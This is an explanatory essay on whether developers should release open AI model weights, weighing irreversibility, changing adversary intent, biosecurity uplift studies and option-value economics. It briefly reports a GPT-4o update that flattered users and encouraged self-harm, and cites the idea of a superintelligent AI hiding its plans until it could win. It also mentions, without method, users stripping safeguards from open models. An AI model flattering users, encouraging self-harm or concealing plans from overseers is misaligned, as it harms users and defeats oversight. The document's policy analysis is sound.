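# Changing adversary intent and the permanence of released AI model weights

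## What releasing model weights means, and where intent enters the decision

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the best-known families. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning they stay on their providers' computers and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface.

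Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, traces the main open-weight releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. Researchers and businesses like such models because they can run them privately, retrain them and usually pay less. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a public fight over whether developers should keep publishing their strongest models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models.

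Part of the debate over releasing model weights is about who could misuse a model today and whether they would. But nobody can take published weights back, and the people and governments able to do great harm with them may want different things in a few years. A war, a change of regime or the radicalization of a single scientist could lead someone to use the same weights differently. This raises the question of whether developers deciding on a release should also consider intentions that people might form later.

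### What a user downloads

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, which the company compressed into a 60.8 GiB file, small enough for a cheap portable drive. Training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, or about 240 years on a single one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the finished model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory and that the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB. Many laptops have that much.

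Training is the expensive part of making a model, and a developer who publishes the weights gives away the result. Everyone else needs only hardware and free software to run it. The largest open models need several chips, but a user who owns none can rent them from a cloud company. The model runs without any connection to its developer.

People often call these models "open source", but most do not meet the strict definition, which also requires publishing the training data and code so that others can study how the developer built the model and build it again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, code and data. Some closed providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training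 it further on their own examples. For misuse, the important step is when the weights leave the provider's computers, because someone who has them can use the model without the training data needed to rebuild it from scratch.

### Why a developer cannot recall a model

A closed provider can, among other things, repair a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not reverse. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

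A closed provider can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close the accounts of people who send them. Some providers check who their customers are before granting access. These measures depend on queries passing through the provider's computers. When a model runs on a user's own machine, the developer can't see the queries and has no account to close. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

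The license is the only remaining control, and it limits use only to the extent that it is enforced. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although Meta's terms forbade it.

Finally, a closed provider can switch a model off for everyone. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government restricted access to it and to Claude Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The nearest equivalent for open weights is to take the files off the websites that host them, which Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could reach both Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the big American cloud companies,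 so that ordinary firms would stop using a banned model. It concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and foreign companies.

A ban would probably greatly reduce the number of users, but a foreign government, or a group that has already saved a copy and intends to use it, would have the least reason to comply. Those are the actors who matter for the gravest harms. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that after release it would have no way to add protections or to "revoke access".

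The download figures for gpt-oss-120b show how little time a developer has to change its mind. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 429,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the first seven days. The total reached 2.7 million after 30 days, 10.3 million after 90, 21.5 million after 180, and 37.8 million by May 23, 2026. Downloads averaged about 114,000 a day over the first three months and about 147,000 a day between the end of the sixth month and late May, even though newer models had come out.

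Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files rather than the number of people who use it, so automated software tests and repeated downloads by one user inflate the total. But a company that downloads the model once and serves it to thousands of employees counts only once, and copies that pass through other websites do not count at all. Nobody knows how many separate copies exist.

The exact number of copies hardly matters for a recall. If only 100,000 people and organizations had kept a copy, and each independently had a 99.99 percent chance of deleting it on request, the chance that no copy survived would be 0.9999 raised to the power of 100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. One surviving copy is enough to defeat the recall, because anyone can duplicate it perfectly.

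### Capability, intent and threat

Security analysts usually define a threat as capability combined with intent, so an actor who lacks either one is not a threat. Intent includes both the wish to do a given harm and the readiness to act on it. A government that wants to attack but holds back for fear of retaliation therefore lacks intent while that fear lasts. Bengio and colleagues use the same two ideas when they write that many users will lack the "skill or incentive" to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated users remain a concern.

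The two ingredients give four kinds of actor. The examples below are invented.

| | Would not cause mass harm | Would cause mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Able to | A government laboratory that studies dangerous viruses in order to make vaccines | A state at war that runs a secret biological weapons program |
| Unable to | A hobbyist who runs chatbots on a laptop | An extremist group with no trained scientists |

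Only the state at war is a threat at present, but publishing a model's weights permanently gives all four at least the model's current abilities. Users can add to these later by retraining the model or connecting it to better tools. Even without such improvements, those abilities are no longer trivial. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched leading American models in two outside tests of cybersecurity skill, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put its overall ability level with a closed model only six months older.

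Actors can change position in the table after the release. The vaccine laboratory moves to the right-hand column if a new government orders it to make weapons, or if one of its scientists comes to support a violent cause. The extremist group moves to the upper row if it recruits a microbiologist. Actors can also move the other way. A state may end its weapons program, and a group may lose its only expert or give up violence. A table that is accurate on the day of release may therefore become inaccurate later.

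If the laboratory uses a closed model and falls into the wrong hands, the provider can close its account once it notices the change. The developer of an open-weight model can do nothing about the copy the laboratory already holds, even if it notices just as quickly.

### Two changes that are easy to confuse

Most writing about the misuse of open models is about hostile actors who gain the ability to do harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, warns that adversaries and malicious groups can use open models even if they lack the resources to design their own. The NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed the question in 2024, wrote that open weights could let a wider range of malicious users exploit and build on a model's abilities. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models will very probably give significant help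 to motivated people of average expertise, in areas from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks.

A released model can itself increase what an adversary is able to do, and a developer can test for that danger before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by retraining it, as an attacker might, on specialized biology and cybersecurity data until it no longer refused requests in those fields. The retrained model stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either field, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model already came close to matching it. These results are good evidence of how much those weights could help a hostile group in 2025, but not of who might become hostile later.

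A capable actor usually turns hostile because of something outside the model, such as a war, a coup or a private conversion to a violent cause. No test of the weights can measure how likely that is. The release may also matter less in such a case, because the actor already has skills and equipment. A state laboratory might learn little about viruses from a chatbot, but it might still work faster with one or gain an ability it lacked, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. A capable actor's change of intent therefore matters to the release decision only to the extent that the weights add to what the actor could do without them.

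The two changes can also happen one after the other, which is the case people most easily overlook. Suppose a model gives a peaceful biology student the ability to cause mass harm. The student moves up a row in the table but stays in the left-hand column. The release has created no identifiable threat, but it has added one more person whose restraint now matters. If a release raised the number of capable actors from 1,000 to 100,000, and one in every 100,000 of them turned hostile each year, the expected number of new threats would rise from one a century to one a year, even though people were no more likely to turn hostile than before.

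Defenders of a release can grant everything above about copies and recall and still argue that the release is acceptable, because the people able to seriously misuse the model (the upper left of the table) do not want to or are deterred. This is the benign-intent argument. Does its premise have to be true only on the day the weights are released, or for as long as the copies can still do serious damage?

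## The view that a release should be judged by today's actors and evidence

Some defenders of open release argue that developers should judge a release by the actors and evidence present at the time, even if capable actors may not stay peaceful. They argue that a developer can measure what a model adds to existing dangers and learn something about who is dangerous now, but nobody can confidently predict what a given government or scientist will want in five years. Almost any useful technology could serve some future enemy, so a developer who ruled out every such use would publish almost nothing. If the world becomes more dangerous, developers and governments can apply a stricter standard to the next model.

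### Marginal risk

This kind of judgment is usually based on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If an encyclopedia already explains how a disease spreads, a model that gives the same explanation has zero marginal risk on that point.

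Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry out the attack and with what resources, then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the defenses already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and lists the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found this analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

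Not every release passes under this method. In their worked examples, the authors found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had run such searches for years and defenders could use the new tools too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

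The finding on software flaws also shows how quickly an estimate can become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model in this way. Open models such as GLM-5.2 have since become much better at cybersecurity. That may help defenders as much as attackers, but the 2024 estimate is not enough to establish whether it does.

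The first step also uses the current list of hostile actors. An analyst could add a guess about future ones under the heading of assumptions, but no step requires it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

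In July 2024 the US government's advisers at the NTIA reached a similar conclusion. They considered restricting the publication of weights, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and they recommended monitoring. They concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. No language model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public information on the internet did, though the NTIA warned that later models might.

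The NTIA says that monitoring "preserves the option" to restrict future classes of weights. A government that monitors well may learn in time that it should stop the publication of stronger models, but it still has no remedy for a model already in circulation that looked harmless on release and later proves dangerous.

US policy has stayed close to the 2024 advice. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that President Trump had signed an order in June for a framework of voluntary testing before release, and that officials were considering whether to extend it to open-weight models. The version that officials showed to AI companies in August covers only closed models and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that a separate dispute over access to Chinese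 models was still under negotiation. There had been talk of trade sanctions against Chinese open-weight developers for allegedly copying American models, but Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had imposed none by mid-October.

Under the August framework, officials review models that a provider could still withdraw but, oddly, exempt those that nobody can recall.

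### The burden of proof

In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. He would also require the evidence for a restriction to reach a minimum level of confidence. Governments do not limit speech, electricity or the web because of unproven dangers, and Brooks sees no reason to treat AI differently.

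He had several reasons to think the evidence fell short in 2025. An international scientific review had called AI's real-world effect on pandemic weapons unclear, along with its effect on the balance between cyberattack and defense. A model is also only part of what an attacker needs. The attacker may still have to order DNA, buy chemicals or move money, and the firms involved can refuse. The drawbacks of restrictions are easier to see. Open developers cannot control what users do, so licensing and liability rules that a closed company can meet may stop them altogether and leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers.

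Some links in that chain are weak. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Brooks treats confidence in an estimate as a third component of risk, alongside probability and severity. This is hard to defend as arithmetic. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model's chance of enabling a catastrophe is zero or 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, and the analyst's uncertainty is no reason to round it down to zero. Requiring confidence before restricting a release makes better sense as a rule about who has to prove their case, because a restriction has immediate drawbacks and officials who could act on the mere possibility of harm could ban almost anything.

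Brooks concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangers are discovered later. He would accept outside testing before release and a written decision that accounts for "known and foreseeable risks". It is foreseeable that some scientists or governments will turn hostile over a decade, even though nobody can foresee which ones, so a developer might have to address that risk even under Brooks's standard.

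Much of the industry took a similar position in July 2026. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. By early August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

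### The benign-intent argument

The benign-intent argument is meant for models that do add dangerous abilities. Put together from its parts, it has three premises:

1. People skilled enough to cause mass death have much to lose and very rarely want to cause it.
2. Deterrence holds back the states that could cause it, or those states have means of their own and gain little from a released model.
3. People who do want mass death lack the skill, and a released model does not give them enough of it.

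If all three premises are true, the release adds little risk of mass harm. The argument needs all three because each covers a different group.

Amodei describes the pattern behind the first and third. He suggests that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined, highly trained molecular biologist who would have to throw away a promising career for no personal benefit. A disturbed loner might want to kill many people but could probably not do much more than carry out a shooting.

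Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection this gives. In a country of 100 million adults, suppose that one in 10,000 would like to cause mass death and that 100,000 have the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, about ten people would have both. If only one skilled person in a million had the motive, the expected number would fall to 0.1. But about 10,000 people would still have the motive without the skill. A model that gave the skill to 1 percent of them would create 100 new threats, a thousand times as many as before. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

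Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation in this way, by raising the loner to the level of a trained virologist. He takes seriously the idea that few people would use such help. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and takes months of patience that most disturbed people may not have. Yet he calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, ideological terrorists are often willing to prepare for a long time, and even a very rare motive needs to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

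The second premise combines a claim about what states are willing to do (deterrence) with one about what they are able to do (having their own means). On deterrence, Amodei writes that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks, and he hopes for some international cooperation on that basis. On means, he argued in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. In that case it hardly matters whether Chinese companies also publish weights. But the claim about means applies only to the few states that have leading AI developers. A country with a good virus laboratory and no such developer might gain a lot from published weights, and for that country the premise depends on deterrence alone.

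### Whether a model can make up for missing skill

The best evidence on the third premise comes from two studies of beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose.

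Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. With models, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

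So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5 percent for people with only the internet and just over 17 percent for people with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds.

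On a test of practical virology problems, novices with access to AI models scored 27.7 percent and novices without them scored 5.1 percent. Experts, who had no models and at most 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2 percent. Almost 90 percent of the novices with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The advantage disappeared on one set of tasks for which the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. Much of the models' value may therefore have come from helping novices find the right information.

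The two results are consistent if models in 2025 were much better at supplying knowledge than at replacing practice. On that evidence, the third premise was roughly right about beginners and the physical side of biology. The evidence is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an attacker can do most of the work on a computer.

Models have also improved since. CAISI's estimate would place GLM-5.2, an open model, ahead of most of the models in these studies in general ability. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are learning to use models better and new tools can automate laboratory work.

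### Which premises hold only for the present

The first premise describes a tendency that will probably last, because skilled people will still have much to lose, even though one scientist's circumstances can change overnight. Deterrence can change too, because it depends on who governs a state, whom it is fighting and what retaliation it fears. But a state that can build its own advanced models is likely to keep that ability.

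The third premise also describes the present. An extremist group without scientists may recruit one, and the results of a trial of 2025 models may not hold for a model released in 2027. The premise is somewhat stronger for any one set of weights, since the file does not improve by itself. To get more out of it, users would have to add better tools, train it further or become more skilled.

A developer who relies on the benign-intent argument is therefore depending on some facts that can change after copies of the weights have spread. Defenders of the view can reply that governments should watch for such changes and act when they happen.

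### Waiting for a first small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander made a case for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts eagerly once they happen, as it did after the September 11 attacks and COVID. He concludes that people who worry about AI should save their limited political influence for dangers where a first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it could win, but not crime committed with open models.

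Alexander writes that hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He points out that the median non-state bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Someone whose anthrax letters would have killed one person would kill two, and a panicked government would ban everything. Until then, the public would benefit from open models, and their supporters would have a chance to show that good uses can keep up with bad ones.

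A ban, however, stops new releases without retrieving old ones. A US ban would also have little effect on developers in China, which Alexander himself says produces the best open models.

Alexander's argument accounts for the problem of old copies, since early attacks would be small. If the first AI-assisted attack kills two people because the available models are still weak, the copies that survive the ban are weak too. This works only if the warning comes early enough. The main difficulty, which Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement.

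How likely that is depends on how fast effectiveness doubles and how often attackers try. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took six months and attempts came at random, on average once every two years, the chance of no attempt during those four and a half years would be about 11 percent. If each doubling took two months, the chance of no attempt would be about 47 percent. Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as they become deadlier, and he thinks hacking alone would get people's attention. Both claims are plausible, but investigators would also have to discover that an attacker had used an open model, which may be hard if the model ran on a private computer.

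Alexander's reasoning fits amateurs better than capable actors who turn hostile. A doubling raises the toll from one death to two only if the attacker would otherwise have killed one person. If a government with an advanced weapons laboratory becomes hostile, its first attack could be large, and it would still have any weights it downloaded in peacetime. An earlier ban prompted by other people's crimes would, at best, have limited how capable those weights were.

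## The view that a release must be judged by the intentions it may meet in future

People who object to judging a release by today's actors argue that evidence about those actors covers only the present, while the released copies last for years. They can accept that nearly all capable actors are peaceful now. However, some of the people and governments able to cause mass harm may come to want to during the model's dangerous life, the period in which its copies still give an attacker a real advantage. The developer therefore needs to know how likely it is that at least one capable actor will be hostile before that period ends. Hostility on the day of release accounts for only a small part of that likelihood.

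This argument depends largely on the fact that nobody can undo a release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a detailed early case for withholding some models, partly for this reason. They agreed that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits until then, but expected some highly capable models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

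Seger and colleagues also explained why the good record of open-source software might not carry over to powerful AI models. Outsiders find and fix flaws in ordinary open-source software, which usually helps defenders more than attackers. With such a model, attackers can remove the safeguards and train in new dangerous abilities, while researchers need a lot of time and money to find a flaw and often have no simple fix for it.

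The case for this view has become more urgent as open models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

Seger and colleagues' case would hold even if nobody's intentions ever changed, because some people already want to do harm. Changing intent extends the case to actors who look harmless. Defenders of open release object that nobody can predict what a given scientist or government will want in five years. They are right about individuals, whose motives, as Amodei wrote, can change for no reason at all. But a fire insurer has to estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones, and a developer would need a similar estimate. This future intent distribution would cover the range of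 intentions that capable actors may hold while the weights remain dangerous, with a probability for each.

### A worked example

Small chances add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 groups worldwide could cause mass harm with the help of a certain model. None is hostile on the day of release, but each has a 0.1 percent chance of turning hostile in any given year, independently of the others.

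The chance that a particular group stays peaceful for a year is 0.999. The chance that all 200 do is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one turns hostile is about 18 percent. Over T years, that chance is very close to 1 − exp(−0.2T), where 0.2 is the average number of groups that turn hostile each year. It reaches 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten, even though an analyst who investigated all 200 groups on the day of release would have correctly found no threat.

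These figures are too pessimistic because they treat the weights as equally dangerous forever, when better defenses and newer models will make old weights matter less. Suppose instead that the chance that the weights still give a particular group a real advantage halves every two years, separately for each group. The advantage then lasts about 2.9 years on average (two divided by the natural logarithm of 2). At 0.2 groups turning hostile per year, an average of 0.58 groups would do so while the weights still help them, and the chance that at least one ever does is 1 − exp(−0.58), or about 44 percent. If the weights stopped being useful to every group at the same moment, that chance would be about 37 percent.

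Suppose the developer had kept the model closed and could detect half of the groups that turn hostile, cutting them off before they did any harm. The average number of groups remaining falls to 0.29, and the chance of at least one falls to about 25 percent. On these numbers, publishing the weights raises the chance that a hostile group gets to use a dangerous model from 25 to 44 percent.

The table shows the chance that at least one of the 200 groups turns hostile while the published weights still help it. This chance depends heavily on how likely each group is to turn hostile in a given year and how quickly the danger from the weights fades.

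| Yearly chance that a group turns | Danger halves every year | Danger halves every two years | Danger halves every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | 6 percent | 13 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 25 percent | 44 percent | 76 percent |
| 1 percent | 94 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |

A developer who believed the top row could reasonably call a change of intent unlikely, while one who believed the bottom row should plan on the weights reaching a hostile group that can use them. The real rate is unknown and may lie outside this range. In the table, making the danger fade twice as fast lowers the 44 percent to 25 percent, and so does catching half of the groups that turn hostile.

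A group whose intent changes may still be far from carrying out an attack. Suppose that one in ten such groups would go on to attack, and that one in ten of those attacks would succeed only because of the weights. The chance that the release leads to a successful attack is then a little under 0.6 percent. Most people would accept that chance in return for a useful model if the attack were a crime that costs a company some money, but if it would kill a million people, the same chance amounts to almost 6,000 expected deaths.

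### When many actors turn at once

The example also assumes that groups turn hostile independently. Suppose instead that a single event, such as a world war, would turn all 200 together, and that this event has a 0.1 percent chance each year. The average number of groups that turn in ten years is still about two, but the chance that any group turns drops from 86 percent to about 1 percent, and in that case all 200 would be hostile at once.

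The chance that at least one group turns hostile is a poor measure of risk if harm grows faster than the number of attackers, as it might when hospitals and emergency services that could cope with two attacks face 200. By that measure, a single event that turns the groups together is far less worrying than groups turning independently. But if harm grew with the square of the number of hostile groups, average harm after ten years would be about 6 units when groups turn independently and about 400 when they turn together.

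Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of release decisions, in which harm can rise disproportionately as attackers' abilities move ahead of defenders'. But Commey's main calculations concern when each actor would find a substitute for a withheld AI model. Commey treats those times as independent, which leaves out shocks that affect many actors at once.

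Real changes of intent probably lie between the two extremes. A war may turn one country's laboratories and military units against another country while most of the world's scientists carry on as before. A coup may change the aims of a single government and of every weapons program it runs.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from a peaceful past. If 200 groups have all stayed peaceful for ten years, an analyst has 2,000 group-years of evidence that groups rarely turn violent independently, but only ten years of evidence about events that would turn them all together. Ten quiet years are quite compatible with a 5 percent yearly chance of such an event.

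### Option value

If intentions may change, keeping a decision open until more is known seems to have an advantage. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s, mostly using forests as the example. A government that preserves a forest this year can still build on the land next year, but if it builds now, it cannot get the old forest back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about the environmental costs is therefore a reason to hold back somewhat on building. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

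Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the reason with two periods and two possible actions, A and B. Someone who waits can see how things turn out and then take the better action, which gives an average result of E[max(A, B)]. Someone who commits now must choose one action for every case, which gives an average of at most max(E[A], E[B]). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts used the averages E[A] and E[B] anyway.

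The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings 10 units more benefit than a closed service in each of two periods, as long as everyone capable stays peaceful. There is a 10 percent chance that a capable group turns hostile just before the second period, in which case the published weights cause a loss of 120 in that period instead of a gain of 10. The closed service is the baseline, set at zero in both periods, and for simplicity is assumed to cause no such loss.

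Publishing at once is worth 10 + 9 − 12, or 7 units on average, and never publishing is worth zero. Keeping the model closed for the first period, and then publishing only if nobody has turned hostile, is worth 9 units on average, because it gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an average loss of 12. A developer who overlooked the option of waiting would publish at once.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, found few studies that had measured the size of this effect in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that the effect justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Something similar may be true of AI. A developer who has no idea whether a model could help to make a weapon will probably learn more that is useful by testing the model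 than by refining an estimate of option value.

### When irreversibility does not favor caution

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) confirmed the usual result that the prospect of more information discourages an irreversible step when the choice is all-or-nothing and fixes everything afterwards. He also showed that the prospect of more information can have the opposite effect when the choice is one of degree.

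In one of Epstein's examples, a person decides how much to spend and how much to save. Money spent now is gone, so spending is partly irreversible. The prospect of better information about investments gives the person a reason to save more, in order to use the information, but also a reason to spend more now, because the future is less worrying. Which reason is stronger depends on the person's attitude to risk. In Epstein's model, more information raises saving if a standard measure of risk aversion is below one, lowers it if the measure is above one, and has no effect at exactly one.

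In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher replied that the cautious result holds much more widely than Epstein's paper suggested. They considered the remaining exceptions special cases that probably matter little in practice.

Epstein and his critics agree about all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a particular set of weights is close to one. But developers also make choices of degree, such as how capable a model to publish or how much biology to leave out of its training data. If a developer expects governments to become much better at detecting and stopping attacks, it might reasonably publish a slightly stronger model today than it would otherwise. Even in the all-or-nothing case, under the theory, the prospect of learning makes waiting more attractive but not always the better choice. If the benefits in the example above were 15 units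 per period instead of 10, publishing at once would be worth 16.5 and waiting 13.5.

Sometimes people learn only by taking the irreversible step. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Developers also learn things from publishing weights that they don't learn from private testing, because thousands of strangers try uses the developer never thought of. But a developer can learn some of this by offering a closed version first and by watching what happens to other companies' open models, so this objection to waiting is weaker for AI than for the first release of a new organism.

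Delay also has ordinary drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that delay often reduces total benefits gradually and sometimes means missing an opportunity. An open model published two years late may have few users because better ones have appeared.

### Noticing a change in time

Fisher explains that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, and that information is worthless if they no longer have a choice.

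The example with two periods shows how reliably a developer must notice hostile turns for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose the developer who waits notices a share s of hostile turns, and publishes whenever it has noticed none. Waiting is then worth 9 − 12(1 − s), or 12s − 3, while publishing at once is worth 7. Waiting is therefore better only if s is above five-sixths, or about 83 percent. A developer who notices half of all hostile turns would do better to publish immediately.

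Waiting to see who turns hostile has a further problem. Fisher's two-period model assumes that the uncertainty ends when the second period begins, but intentions never settle in this way. If every capable group is peaceful after two years of waiting, the developer can publish, but a group may still turn hostile in the third or fourth year, when copies of the weights are already in circulation. A peaceful period is evidence that intentions change slowly, but it does not rule out a later change.

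Waiting is more useful for learning about the model and improving defenses. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, and they expect some models to become safe to publish once society is better protected. A group with the same hostile intent could then do less harm with the same weights.

A closed provider can also cut off a customer whose intentions change, for as long as the service runs. The value of this control is roughly the average number of groups that turn hostile while the model is still dangerous, multiplied by the share that the provider stops in time and by the harm each would have done with the model's help. In the worked example, an average of 0.58 groups turn hostile and the provider stops half of them, so control is worth 0.29 times the harm from an average hostile group. If the provider stops only one in twenty, control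 is worth about 0.03 times that harm, and a fairly modest benefit from openness would outweigh it.

A provider's control over access is most useful against some of the shocks that turn many actors hostile at once. The provider would learn about a war or a coup from the news and could close every account in the country concerned within hours. A biologist who privately comes to support a violent cause is much harder to notice, especially if the biologist's questions look like routine work. A government planning an attack would also have a reason to behave normally until it had what it needed.

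Closing an account does not take back what the customer has already learned. A laboratory that used a closed model for three years to improve its methods keeps the improved methods after the provider cuts it off. Cutting off access helps only with the questions the laboratory still needs to ask.

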